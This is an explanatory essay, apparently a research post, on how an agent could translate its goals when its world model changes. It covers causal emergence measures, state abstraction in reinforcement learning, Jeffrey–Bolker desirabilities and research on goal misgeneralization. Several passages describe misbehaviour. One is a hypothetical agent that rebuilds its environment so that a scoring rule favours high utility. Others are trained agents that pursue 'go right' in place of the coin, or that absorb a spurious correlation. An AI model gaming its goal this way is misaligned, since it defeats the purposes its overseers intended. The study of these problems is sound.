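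Hoel chose these because more than a dozen measures of causation, from philosophy, psychology and statistics, combine some version of the two. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a 2023 survey, reports that Comolatti and Hoel compared EI with many such measures and found causal emergence under a wide range of them. This partly answers the worry that EI might be the wrong measure, though measures built from the same two ingredients could easily share a fault.

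Determinism generalises sufficiency to a whole system, and 1 − degeneracy, or *specificity*, does the same for necessity. The new score is

CP = determinism + specificity − 1

which is EI divided by log₂ n. The number of states therefore no longer counts in a model's favour.

Hoel divides CP among the scales as follows:

1. Calculate CP for every scale whose dynamics are consistent with those of the microscale.
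2. Take the scale with the highest CP as the endpoint. If several tie, take the one that keeps the most states.
3. Find the longest path from the microscale to the endpoint on which each step merges some of the blocks of the scale before.
4. Credit each scale on the path with the change in CP since the previous one.

For the cat, the microscale has a CP of 0.41. Merging two of the rooms raises it to 0.58, and merging all three raises it to 1. The three scales therefore contribute 0.41, 0.17 and 0.42. Hoel also measures how evenly a system's gains are spread over the steps of the path, and calls this its *emergent complexity*. Of two similar eight-state systems, the one with some structure between the microscale and the endpoint scores 2.07 bits and the other 1.67.

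Hoel argues that the new theory identifies causal emergence in cases where EI does not. Suppose a system has two groups of four states, and each state leads to a random member of its own group. EI is 1 bit for both the eight-state model and the two-state one, so there is no causal emergence by the old definition, but CP rises from 1/3 in the eight-state model to 1 in the two-state one. He adds that CP can rise even if both models start from the same distribution, which answers the complaint that causal emergence depended on changing the distribution between scales.

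It answers only part of Aaronson's objection. With matching distributions, the coarse model still can't carry more information than the fine one, and here each carries 1 bit. That bit is a larger share of the maximum for a model of the coarse model's size, because the maximum falls from 3 bits to 1. The share is worth knowing if you want a reliable model, but it again depends on how one normalises.

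The choice between the two scores also changes which scale wins. For the noisy switch with an unplugged state, they are:

| Grouping of the five states | EI (bits) | CP |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 1.02 | 0.44 |
| By x, with "unplugged" apart | 1.04 | 0.66 |
| By y, with "unplugged" apart | 1.04 | 0.66 |
| By whether the bits are equal, with "unplugged" apart | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Plugged in or unplugged | 1.00 | 1.00 |

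CP is highest for a grouping that puts all four states of the working switch together, so "on" is not a separate state at that scale. An agent can't state its goal at that scale, so it can't reach it there. x and y are also as closely tied as before.

### The whole lattice of scales

A single path leaves out most scales. The cat's path could have begun by merging rooms 1 and 2, or 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, and Hoel's method requires picking one. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, avoid this choice by scoring every partition. They arrange the partitions in a *lattice*, a diagram in which each partition is above all those that subdivide it. A partition's contribution is its CP minus the highest CP of any partition below it. Partitions with a positive contribution form the system's *emergent hierarchy*.

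Five of the cat's 15 scales remain: the microscale, the three that each merge two rooms, and the one that merges all three. The microscale contributes 0.41, each two-room merger 0.17, and the three-room merger 0.42. These contributions add up to about 1.35, although CP can't exceed 1. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the contributions don't generally add up to the maximum. This makes it hard to read them as shares of a total.

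The method does find sensible groupings in small systems. One of Jansma and Hoel's examples has five states: one that the system leaves and doesn't return to, two that form a cycle, and two where it ends up. Only five of the 52 partitions contribute, and the partition into those three groups contributes the most. In a six-state example, CP is 0.63 at the microscale, 0.84 when the states are grouped into the right three pairs, and only 0.13 for another grouping into three blocks.

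Jansma and Hoel also grew networks of 40 states by adding one state at a time, varying how strongly new states tended to link to well-connected ones. When this tendency was weak, the contributing scales clustered near the microscale, and when it was strong, they clustered near the coarsest scales. The contributions were spread most widely and unevenly in between, around the setting that produces what network scientists call scale-free networks. The 40-state results come from sampling the lattice, which is too large to search in full.

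They can also build systems to specification. For example, by linking states into cycles, they made systems with 877 possible scales in which only one macroscale adds anything to the microscale.

None of this breaks the switch's tie. Under *a*, CP is already 1 at the microscale, so no coarser scale can add anything, and "x = 1" and "y = 1" both contribute zero. With noise and an unplugged state, 15 of the 52 scales contribute, and the groupings by x and by y contribute 0.15 each.

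### Should a goal follow the best scale?

If one scale did score clearly higher than the rest, the best argument for using it as φ would probably be about how the agent formed its concepts. Hoel suggests that scientists unwittingly look for models that use much of a system's causal capacity. If the agent formed its old concepts in a similar way, they probably lie at high-scoring scales, so the score is some evidence of which distinction an old word referred to. That would be a reason to prefer "x = 1" to "both bits are 1", but a fairly weak one, since the agent may have picked up the word from a designer who cared about something else.

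The score does badly as a rule for what to value, even in the simplest example. Suppose the cat's owner likes having it in the kitchen, which is room 1. EI and CP are both highest when all three rooms are in one block, and with that grouping the translated utility U(φ(s)) must give them the same value. Under that utility, the owner would have no reason to carry the cat into the kitchen, even if it took no effort. The cat will probably wander off within a minute, which might be a reason not to bother, but it isn't a reason to stop preferring the kitchen.

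The scale with the highest score also depends on facts that have nothing to do with the goal. If someone shuts all the doors, the cat stays in whichever room it is in. Each of the four states then leads to itself, so EI is 2 bits for the fine model, and the scale that keeps the rooms separate scores highest. An owner who cared only about the distinctions made by the highest-scoring scale would start to care which room the cat was in when the doors were shut, and stop when they were opened again.

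Jansma and Hoel show how to change a system's transitions so that a chosen scale stands out. If φ had to be the highest-scoring scale, an agent could exploit this by rebuilding part of its environment until the scale that scored highest also gave it a high utility. That takes more work than relabelling the switch at noon, but it defeats the goal in the same way.

People sometimes care about causal contribution itself. Jansma and Hoel claim that human freedom requires the psychological scale to add something to the causal workings of the brain and body, and they worry that brain implants could undermine this. Someone who values people having control over their own lives might reasonably want to know whether people's decisions still make a difference, and a measure like CP could help them find out, if anyone could calculate it for a brain. But the causal score matters here because of what this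 person already values, and it would not help someone deciding between carbon-12 and carbon-14.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, present a framework that applies to any property of a description that someone wants to improve, of which EI is only one example. They simplify polygons from 81 corners to 9 and measure two kinds of symmetry. Both measures improve for one polygon, but for a second polygon one improves and the other gets worse, so whether the simpler description is better depends on which symmetry matters. They conclude that a coarse-graining can be optimal only relative to a chosen property and a set of permitted maps, and that even then several maps may tie.

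Eberhardt and Lee would start from the effects instead. To predict exactly where a football will hit the goal, you need a very detailed description of the kick. A goalkeeper facing a penalty only needs to know whether the ball will go left or right, so a much coarser description is enough. The goalkeeper's job, rather than the dynamics of the ball, determines which differences in the outcome matter. Once someone has decided which ones matter, they can work out which differences in the cause to keep.

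## Can an agent's purposes choose the map?

The goalkeeper can ignore most details of the kick because they already know they want to be on the right side of the goal when the ball arrives. Researchers in two fields have turned this reasoning into methods for choosing macrostates. Both methods assume that the user knows what they want from each microstate, but an agent in an ontological crisis usually doesn't.

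### Paying for accuracy

*Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues, 2014) presents a method called *state space compression*. The scientist starts with the microstates and their laws, an *observable* (the quantity to predict), a measure of how bad each wrong prediction is, and weights for how much each future time matters. The scientist then looks for a coarse-graining map φ, laws for the macrostates, and a rule for calculating the observable from the macrostate. The best combination minimizes the total of prediction error, the computing needed to run the macrostate laws, and the effort of measuring the initial macrostate.

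One of their examples is a flock of birds. A complete description of 1,000 birds takes 6,000 numbers, three for each bird's position and three for its velocity. Someone who only wants to know where the centre of the flock will be might need only 15: the centre's position, the flock's total momentum, and nine numbers for an ellipsoid that roughly fits its shape. The owner of one bird would need a different description.

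The costs are essential because, as *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen* (2016) points out, keeping every microstate separate would be the best choice if only accuracy mattered. The result also depends on how error is measured, and Wolpert and colleagues suggest trying several measures.

### Grouping states by what to do in them

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from rewards, has a similar method. The environment is a Markov chain with actions, and each action in each state earns some reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the most reward in the long run. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate five conditions for merging states that they had set out in 2006:

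| Merged states must have the same | Does planning with the blocks give a best policy? | Does learning with the blocks give a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each block | yes | yes |
| Value for every action, under every policy | yes | yes |
| Value for every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | yes | yes |
| Best action, with the same value | yes | yes, but the estimated values may never settle |
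| Best action | not always | not always |

The last condition can fail because it ignores how good the states are. Suppose an agent can enter a warm room or a cold one, and can only sit once inside. Sitting is the best action in both rooms, but an agent that merges them into one state has no reason to choose the door to the warm one.

The first condition is also weaker than it looks. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) shows that two states can meet it and still have different values under a policy that acts differently in each. For example, an agent that merges two identical rooms but behaves well in one and badly in the other will misjudge the value of both.

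Walsh and colleagues compare three of the conditions in a small grid world whose state also includes a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and is never worth taking. An agent that needs the value of every action must track the colour, while one that needs only the best action and its value can ignore it. Neither agent needs the counter. If the agent merges all states that share a best action, only the horizontal position is left, and planning with only that position goes wrong.

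Now suppose the two-bit switch controls a lamp with two bulbs, where x lights the left bulb and y the right. The agent earns a point for every minute that ends with at least one bulb lit. Each minute it can wait, press *a*, which flips both bits, or press *b*, which flips x.

| Microstate | Wait | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | lit | dark | lit |
| (1,0) | lit | lit | dark |
| (0,1) | lit | lit | lit |
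| (0,0) | dark | lit | lit |

No two rows are alike, so an agent that needs the value of every action has to keep all four states separate. But every state has an action that leaves a bulb lit, so the best action is worth the same in all of them. If the agent needs only a best action and its value, six of the seven two-block partitions are enough.

One of the six partitions records only whether the bits are equal. The agent presses *b* when they are equal and waits when they aren't, and every minute ends with a bulb lit. But this partition puts (1,1) and (0,0) in the same block, and the agent had always called one "on" and the other "off". So a partition can be enough for choosing the right action every time without recording whether the agent has what it wants.

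### Where the values come from

Both methods require someone to supply values for the detailed states at the start. In state space compression, the scientist's observable is already defined on the microstates, and in reinforcement learning, the agent's reward depends on the fine state. The third and fourth conditions in the list require more, because checking them means first finding the best policy's values in the detailed environment. Walsh and colleagues admit that this can take a daunting amount of time, but think it worthwhile if the agent can reuse the result in similar environments.

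The agent with the switch could try to fill in the missing values with the translated utility U(φ(s)), but it needs φ to calculate that. If it assumes that "on" means x = 1, it will reward itself whenever x is 1, and both methods will select x as the variable to track. Assuming that "on" means y = 1 leads to y in the same way. Each assumption seems to confirm itself, and the results are equally good because each bit follows exact laws of its own.

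State space compression could break the tie by favoring the variable that is easier to measure. For example, the agent might be able to see x from outside but have to open the case to read y. That would make x easier to measure, but it isn't a reason to want x to be 1.

### Four reasons to want the light

The agent may be able to find the missing values by asking why it wanted the switch on. Suppose its owner wanted light. If only x were wired to a lamp, "on" would mean x = 1. Knowing the purpose would also resolve the earlier case in which the lamp was lit only when both bits were 1 and no map could keep both of the agent's old laws. An agent that wanted the switch on only to light the lamp should keep the law about the lamp and give up the law about *a*.

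With two bulbs, wanting light isn't specific enough, and the agent has to know what the light was for:

| What the owner wanted light for | Is (1,0), left bulb only, enough? | Is (0,1), right bulb only, enough? | "On" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading at a desk on the left | yes | no | x = 1 |
| Reading at a desk on the right | no | yes | y = 1 |
| Crossing the room without tripping | yes | yes | at least one |
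| Photographing documents, which takes both bulbs | no | no | both |

All four purposes fit the agent's history, because both bulbs had always gone on and off together. They are not hard to tell apart, though, because the owner knows where the desk is and anyone can check whether a page is readable with only the left bulb lit. The agent had no opinion about (1,0), but its owner's reason for wanting the switch on still applies to it.

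The reasons behind a goal can fail to settle which new states count, though. The owner may have wanted the light both to read by and to discourage burglars, and the left bulb might do only one of these. The old goal never required the owner to weigh one against the other. Or "readable" may be vague in dim light, so the agent has to ask what the reading was for. It can stop asking when it reaches a reason that clearly covers the new states, but there may be no such reason. An agent whose program merely assigns 1 to "on" has no reasons, so it depends on someone else having them.

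When the reasons are available, they can provide a ranking of the "on" states as well as a map. Someone who reads at the left-hand desk may find one bulb adequate and two bulbs better. The translated utility can't express this, because it gives every "on" state the same value. An agent that knows why it wanted the switch on would often do better to value the light directly and stop using φ.

### Is the choice up to the agent?

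Many people think that no fact settles the remaining cases. Arbital's comparison of carbon-14 with chimpanzees already suggested that classifying a borderline case is partly a value judgement. Wei Dai goes further in *Ontological crisis in humans*, which describes a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its utility function can only take everyday objects such as coins as input, so the robot crashes when a prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics.

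Dai thinks people are in a similar position. In our everyday models, the world consists of ourselves, other people and dumb matter. Someone's pain is like a label attached to that person, but physics contains no such labels. People mostly avoid the problem by keeping their old model and consulting physics when they need a better prediction. Dai considers this rather clever but doubts it will work in a future where people may have huge numbers of copies or merge into group minds.

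Dai also raises the possibility that no acceptable translation exists. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would want a principled translation, but evolution put our everyday models together piecemeal, and there may not be one. One commenter replies that the problem has too many solutions rather than too few, and that demanding a unique translation would be a mistake.

The commenter's reply fits the switch. All four maps preserve everything the agent ever had, so if it wanted the switch on for its own sake, it could adopt any of them consistently with its old goal. Dai's worry still has some force, because the choice determines whether the agent will press *b*, and an agent that dislikes arbitrary choices may not want to settle that at random. But the claim that no fact settles the matter is too strong for the owner with a desk on the left, because adopting "y = 1" would be a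 mistake by that owner's own standards.

The opposing view is that people who reflect on their reasons can usually work out what should count. Arbital's default, which is to carry the old value over to whatever the thing turns out to be made of, fits this view. Arbital describes the aim as reducing the tension between our built-in ideas and reality with as little added complexity as possible. A sock is an easy case because you can see that it is just woven threads, whereas nobody can yet explain in detail what makes up a mind. Arbital holds that the same principle applies to both, however hard it is to see the connection.

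For the switch, reflection works if the agent wanted light to read by. If it wanted the switch on for its own sake, it could imagine having always known about the two bits, but then it might never have formed the idea of "on", and might have wanted x to be 1, or y to be 1, or neither. The two-dimensional account of meaning ran into a similar difficulty, since even an ideally informed speaker may have no verdict on some cases. So "usually" is a reasonable claim about goals that people have for a reason, but a much less reasonable one about goals that an engineer simply typed in.

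### Goals without microstates

A third position is that the agent doesn't need a value for every microstate. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski argues against what he calls *reductive utility*, the view that a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe and that a rational agent has a computable function that gives each world a number. If the agent cares about beauty, the function has to identify it from the arrangement of quarks.

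Demski prefers a framework that Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It assigns probabilities and *desirabilities* to propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take an umbrella". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives Jeffrey's equation for the desirability of a proposition p that can be true in several mutually exclusive ways p₁, p₂ and so on:

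Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

where P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ if p is true. For example, if rain is worth 4 to you when you stay at home and −6 when you go to the beach, and you would stay at home 80 per cent of the time if it rained, then rain is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.

The equation doesn't require the pᵢ to be complete descriptions of the world. In Bolker's version they can't be, because every proposition divides into more specific ones, for instance by how some coin lands. The main condition on preferences, *Averaging*, is that "p or q" is never better or worse than both p and q. Bolker proved that an agent whose preferences meet this and a few more technical conditions behaves as if it were maximising desirability. But two sets of probabilities can fit the same preferences and still differ on which of two propositions is more likely.

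Demski argues that tables and quarks have equal standing in this framework. An agent can value "there is a table here" directly, as long as its values are consistent with each other. He adds that some reasonable goals can't be computed from complete worlds. Suppose an agent gains 10 if it ever presses a certain button and loses 10 if it never does. A program that searched an endless history for the day the agent pressed the button would never finish if there were no such day. An agent that works with propositions needs only a current estimate of the probability that it will ever press the button.

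*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends the same framework because it includes only events that the agent thinks are possible. An agent that had never thought of (1,0) would not assign it a desirability, and this would not be a defect. This describes the old goal more naturally than a utility function that is undefined at (1,0).

But the agent now believes that (1,0) is possible, and pressing *b* at (0,0) would produce it. Suppose it decides that (1,0) would count as "on", and that if the switch is on, there is a 1 per cent chance that it is in (1,0) and a 99 per cent chance that it is in (1,1). If the desirability of "on" is still 1, Jeffrey's equation allows all of these:

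| Desirability of (1,0) | Desirability of (1,1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.01 |
| −98 | 2 |

The rarer the new state, the less the old value constrains it. London and Mohseni's principle for refining options had the same limitation because it fixed only the average.

The agent could instead remain unsure whether (1,0) counts as "on" and treat "(1,0) and on" and "(1,0) and off" as two propositions. If it gave them equal probability and valued them at 1 and 0, then (1,0) would be worth one half. This is de Blanc's average again, and it has the same flaw, because no observation could show which proposition was true.

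A reviewer commenting on Demski's post agrees that changing ontologies pose a real problem but finds only "some hint of a solution at best". The reviewer asks what language the propositions are in and how observations should change their desirabilities, and argues that infra-Bayesian physicalism handles new ontologies while keeping a utility function, though with restrictions of its own. The switch example supports the first complaint. Demski is right that an agent can go on valuing "the owner can read" without classifying every arrangement of particles, but his framework doesn't supply a value for (1,0).

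### A coin at the end of the level

Researchers have studied what trained systems do when two features that always coincided in training no longer do. The best-known test uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin was somewhere else. The agent often went past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards throughout training, like the two bits of the switch.

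A little variety in training makes a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level learned to get coins wherever they were placed.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to solve the problem without any rewards from the new levels. They use *model splintering* for a change so large that an agent's old concepts stop applying, and *concept extrapolation* for extending those concepts safely to the new conditions. Their algorithm, called ACE, worked as follows:

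1. It learned from the training levels which situations earned a reward.
2. It explored 50 new levels, recording images from the first 50 time steps of each but receiving no rewards.
3. It produced two candidate goals that fit the training data, which turned out to correspond to going right and getting the coin.
4. A person looked at one typical image of success for each candidate and picked the right one.
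5. The agent practised in the new levels, rewarding itself according to the chosen goal.

They also tested a "prudent" version that skipped the fourth step and pursued the average of the two candidates. On 50,000 new levels, the results were:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random angles | 55.50 |
| Standard training | 59.13 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42 |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70 |

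The first row shows that simply moving right gets the coin more than half the time, so the standard agent's 59 per cent isn't a success. The last row is harder to interpret because ACE practised in the new levels and the standard agent did not, and Armstrong and colleagues don't report how often an agent rewarded for coins in those levels would succeed. Some of the remaining failures may be due to lava rather than a wrong goal. Several of the researchers also worked for the company that owns ACE. Still, they describe levels in which the ACE agent turned back for the coin while the standard agent kept jumping at the far wall, which is fairly direct evidence that the two agents had different goals.

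The prudent agent did quite well because a player can often both get the coin and go to the end. If the switch is at (0,0) and *b* is the only button that still works, an agent can't compromise like this between "x = 1" and "y = 1". Pressing *b* leads to (1,0), which is "on" if "on" means x = 1 but not if it means y = 1.

### Models that disagree on purpose

ACE is one of several methods that look for multiple concepts instead of one. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee and colleagues trained several classifiers that all fit the training data but gave different answers on new inputs, then used a few labels to pick one. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) took a similar approach, on the grounds that training data alone can't always show which features will still work elsewhere.

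For N classifiers, Lee and colleagues calculate that the number of randomly chosen labels needed to find the best one with probability 1 − δ is

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best and the second best. With two classifiers and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 35 labels if the gap is 50 percentage points and nearly 900 if it is 10. Someone who can choose which cases to label may need far fewer. For the switch, two answers are enough to identify one of the four maps: whether (1,0) is on, and whether (0,1) is.

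These methods don't guarantee that the right concept is among the candidates. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* reports that accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points when the second-best learning algorithm was used instead of the best one, and that training more classifiers didn't solve the problem.

More recent work treats the ambiguity as basic. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, note that most earlier research relied on at least a few labelled examples in which one feature appeared without the other. Without such examples, they write, the correct generalisation is "fundamentally underspecified", and they propose learning a set of concepts that all fit the data. *DIVERSE*, presented in 2026, modifies a trained image classifier to find others that match its accuracy but make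 different predictions, and found several for each of three image datasets.

However, a trained system still classifies the ambiguous cases. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers filtered restaurant reviews so that the positive ones always mentioned ambiance and the negative ones never did. They trained a language model on 4,038 of these reviews and set aside 4,279 counterexamples for testing. The model learned to call a review positive when it mentioned ambiance. An artificial agent may therefore acquire a map of the new states from the tendencies of its training method, before anyone has considered which map it should have.

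How completely the features coincide matters a great deal. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested ways of finding known concepts inside language models. Some worked steadily until the correlation between two concepts in the training data passed 0.5, and the most robust worked less well only when the correlation was nearly complete. Rare exceptions can be enough for training too, if the method gives them enough weight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains an agent to minimise its largest shortfall in any situation instead of maximising its average reward, so a situation that separates the two goals can affect training even if it hardly ever occurs. The paper proves that an ideal version of this training prevents an agent from learning the wrong goal. Existing versions did better than ordinary training but still failed sometimes. The proof assumes that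 the rewards in those rare situations are correct, so someone must already have decided that the coin is what matters.

People can also supply the missing information by judging that two things are equally good. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trains models on such ties to stop them relying on irrelevant features. When researchers reversed the misleading correlation, carefully selected ties gave higher accuracy than a larger number of randomly chosen ones. If the lamp's owner judged (1,1) and (1,0) equally good, the agent would learn that the right bulb doesn't matter while the left one is lit. The method starts from an existing pool of ties and leaves open how to construct reliable ones.
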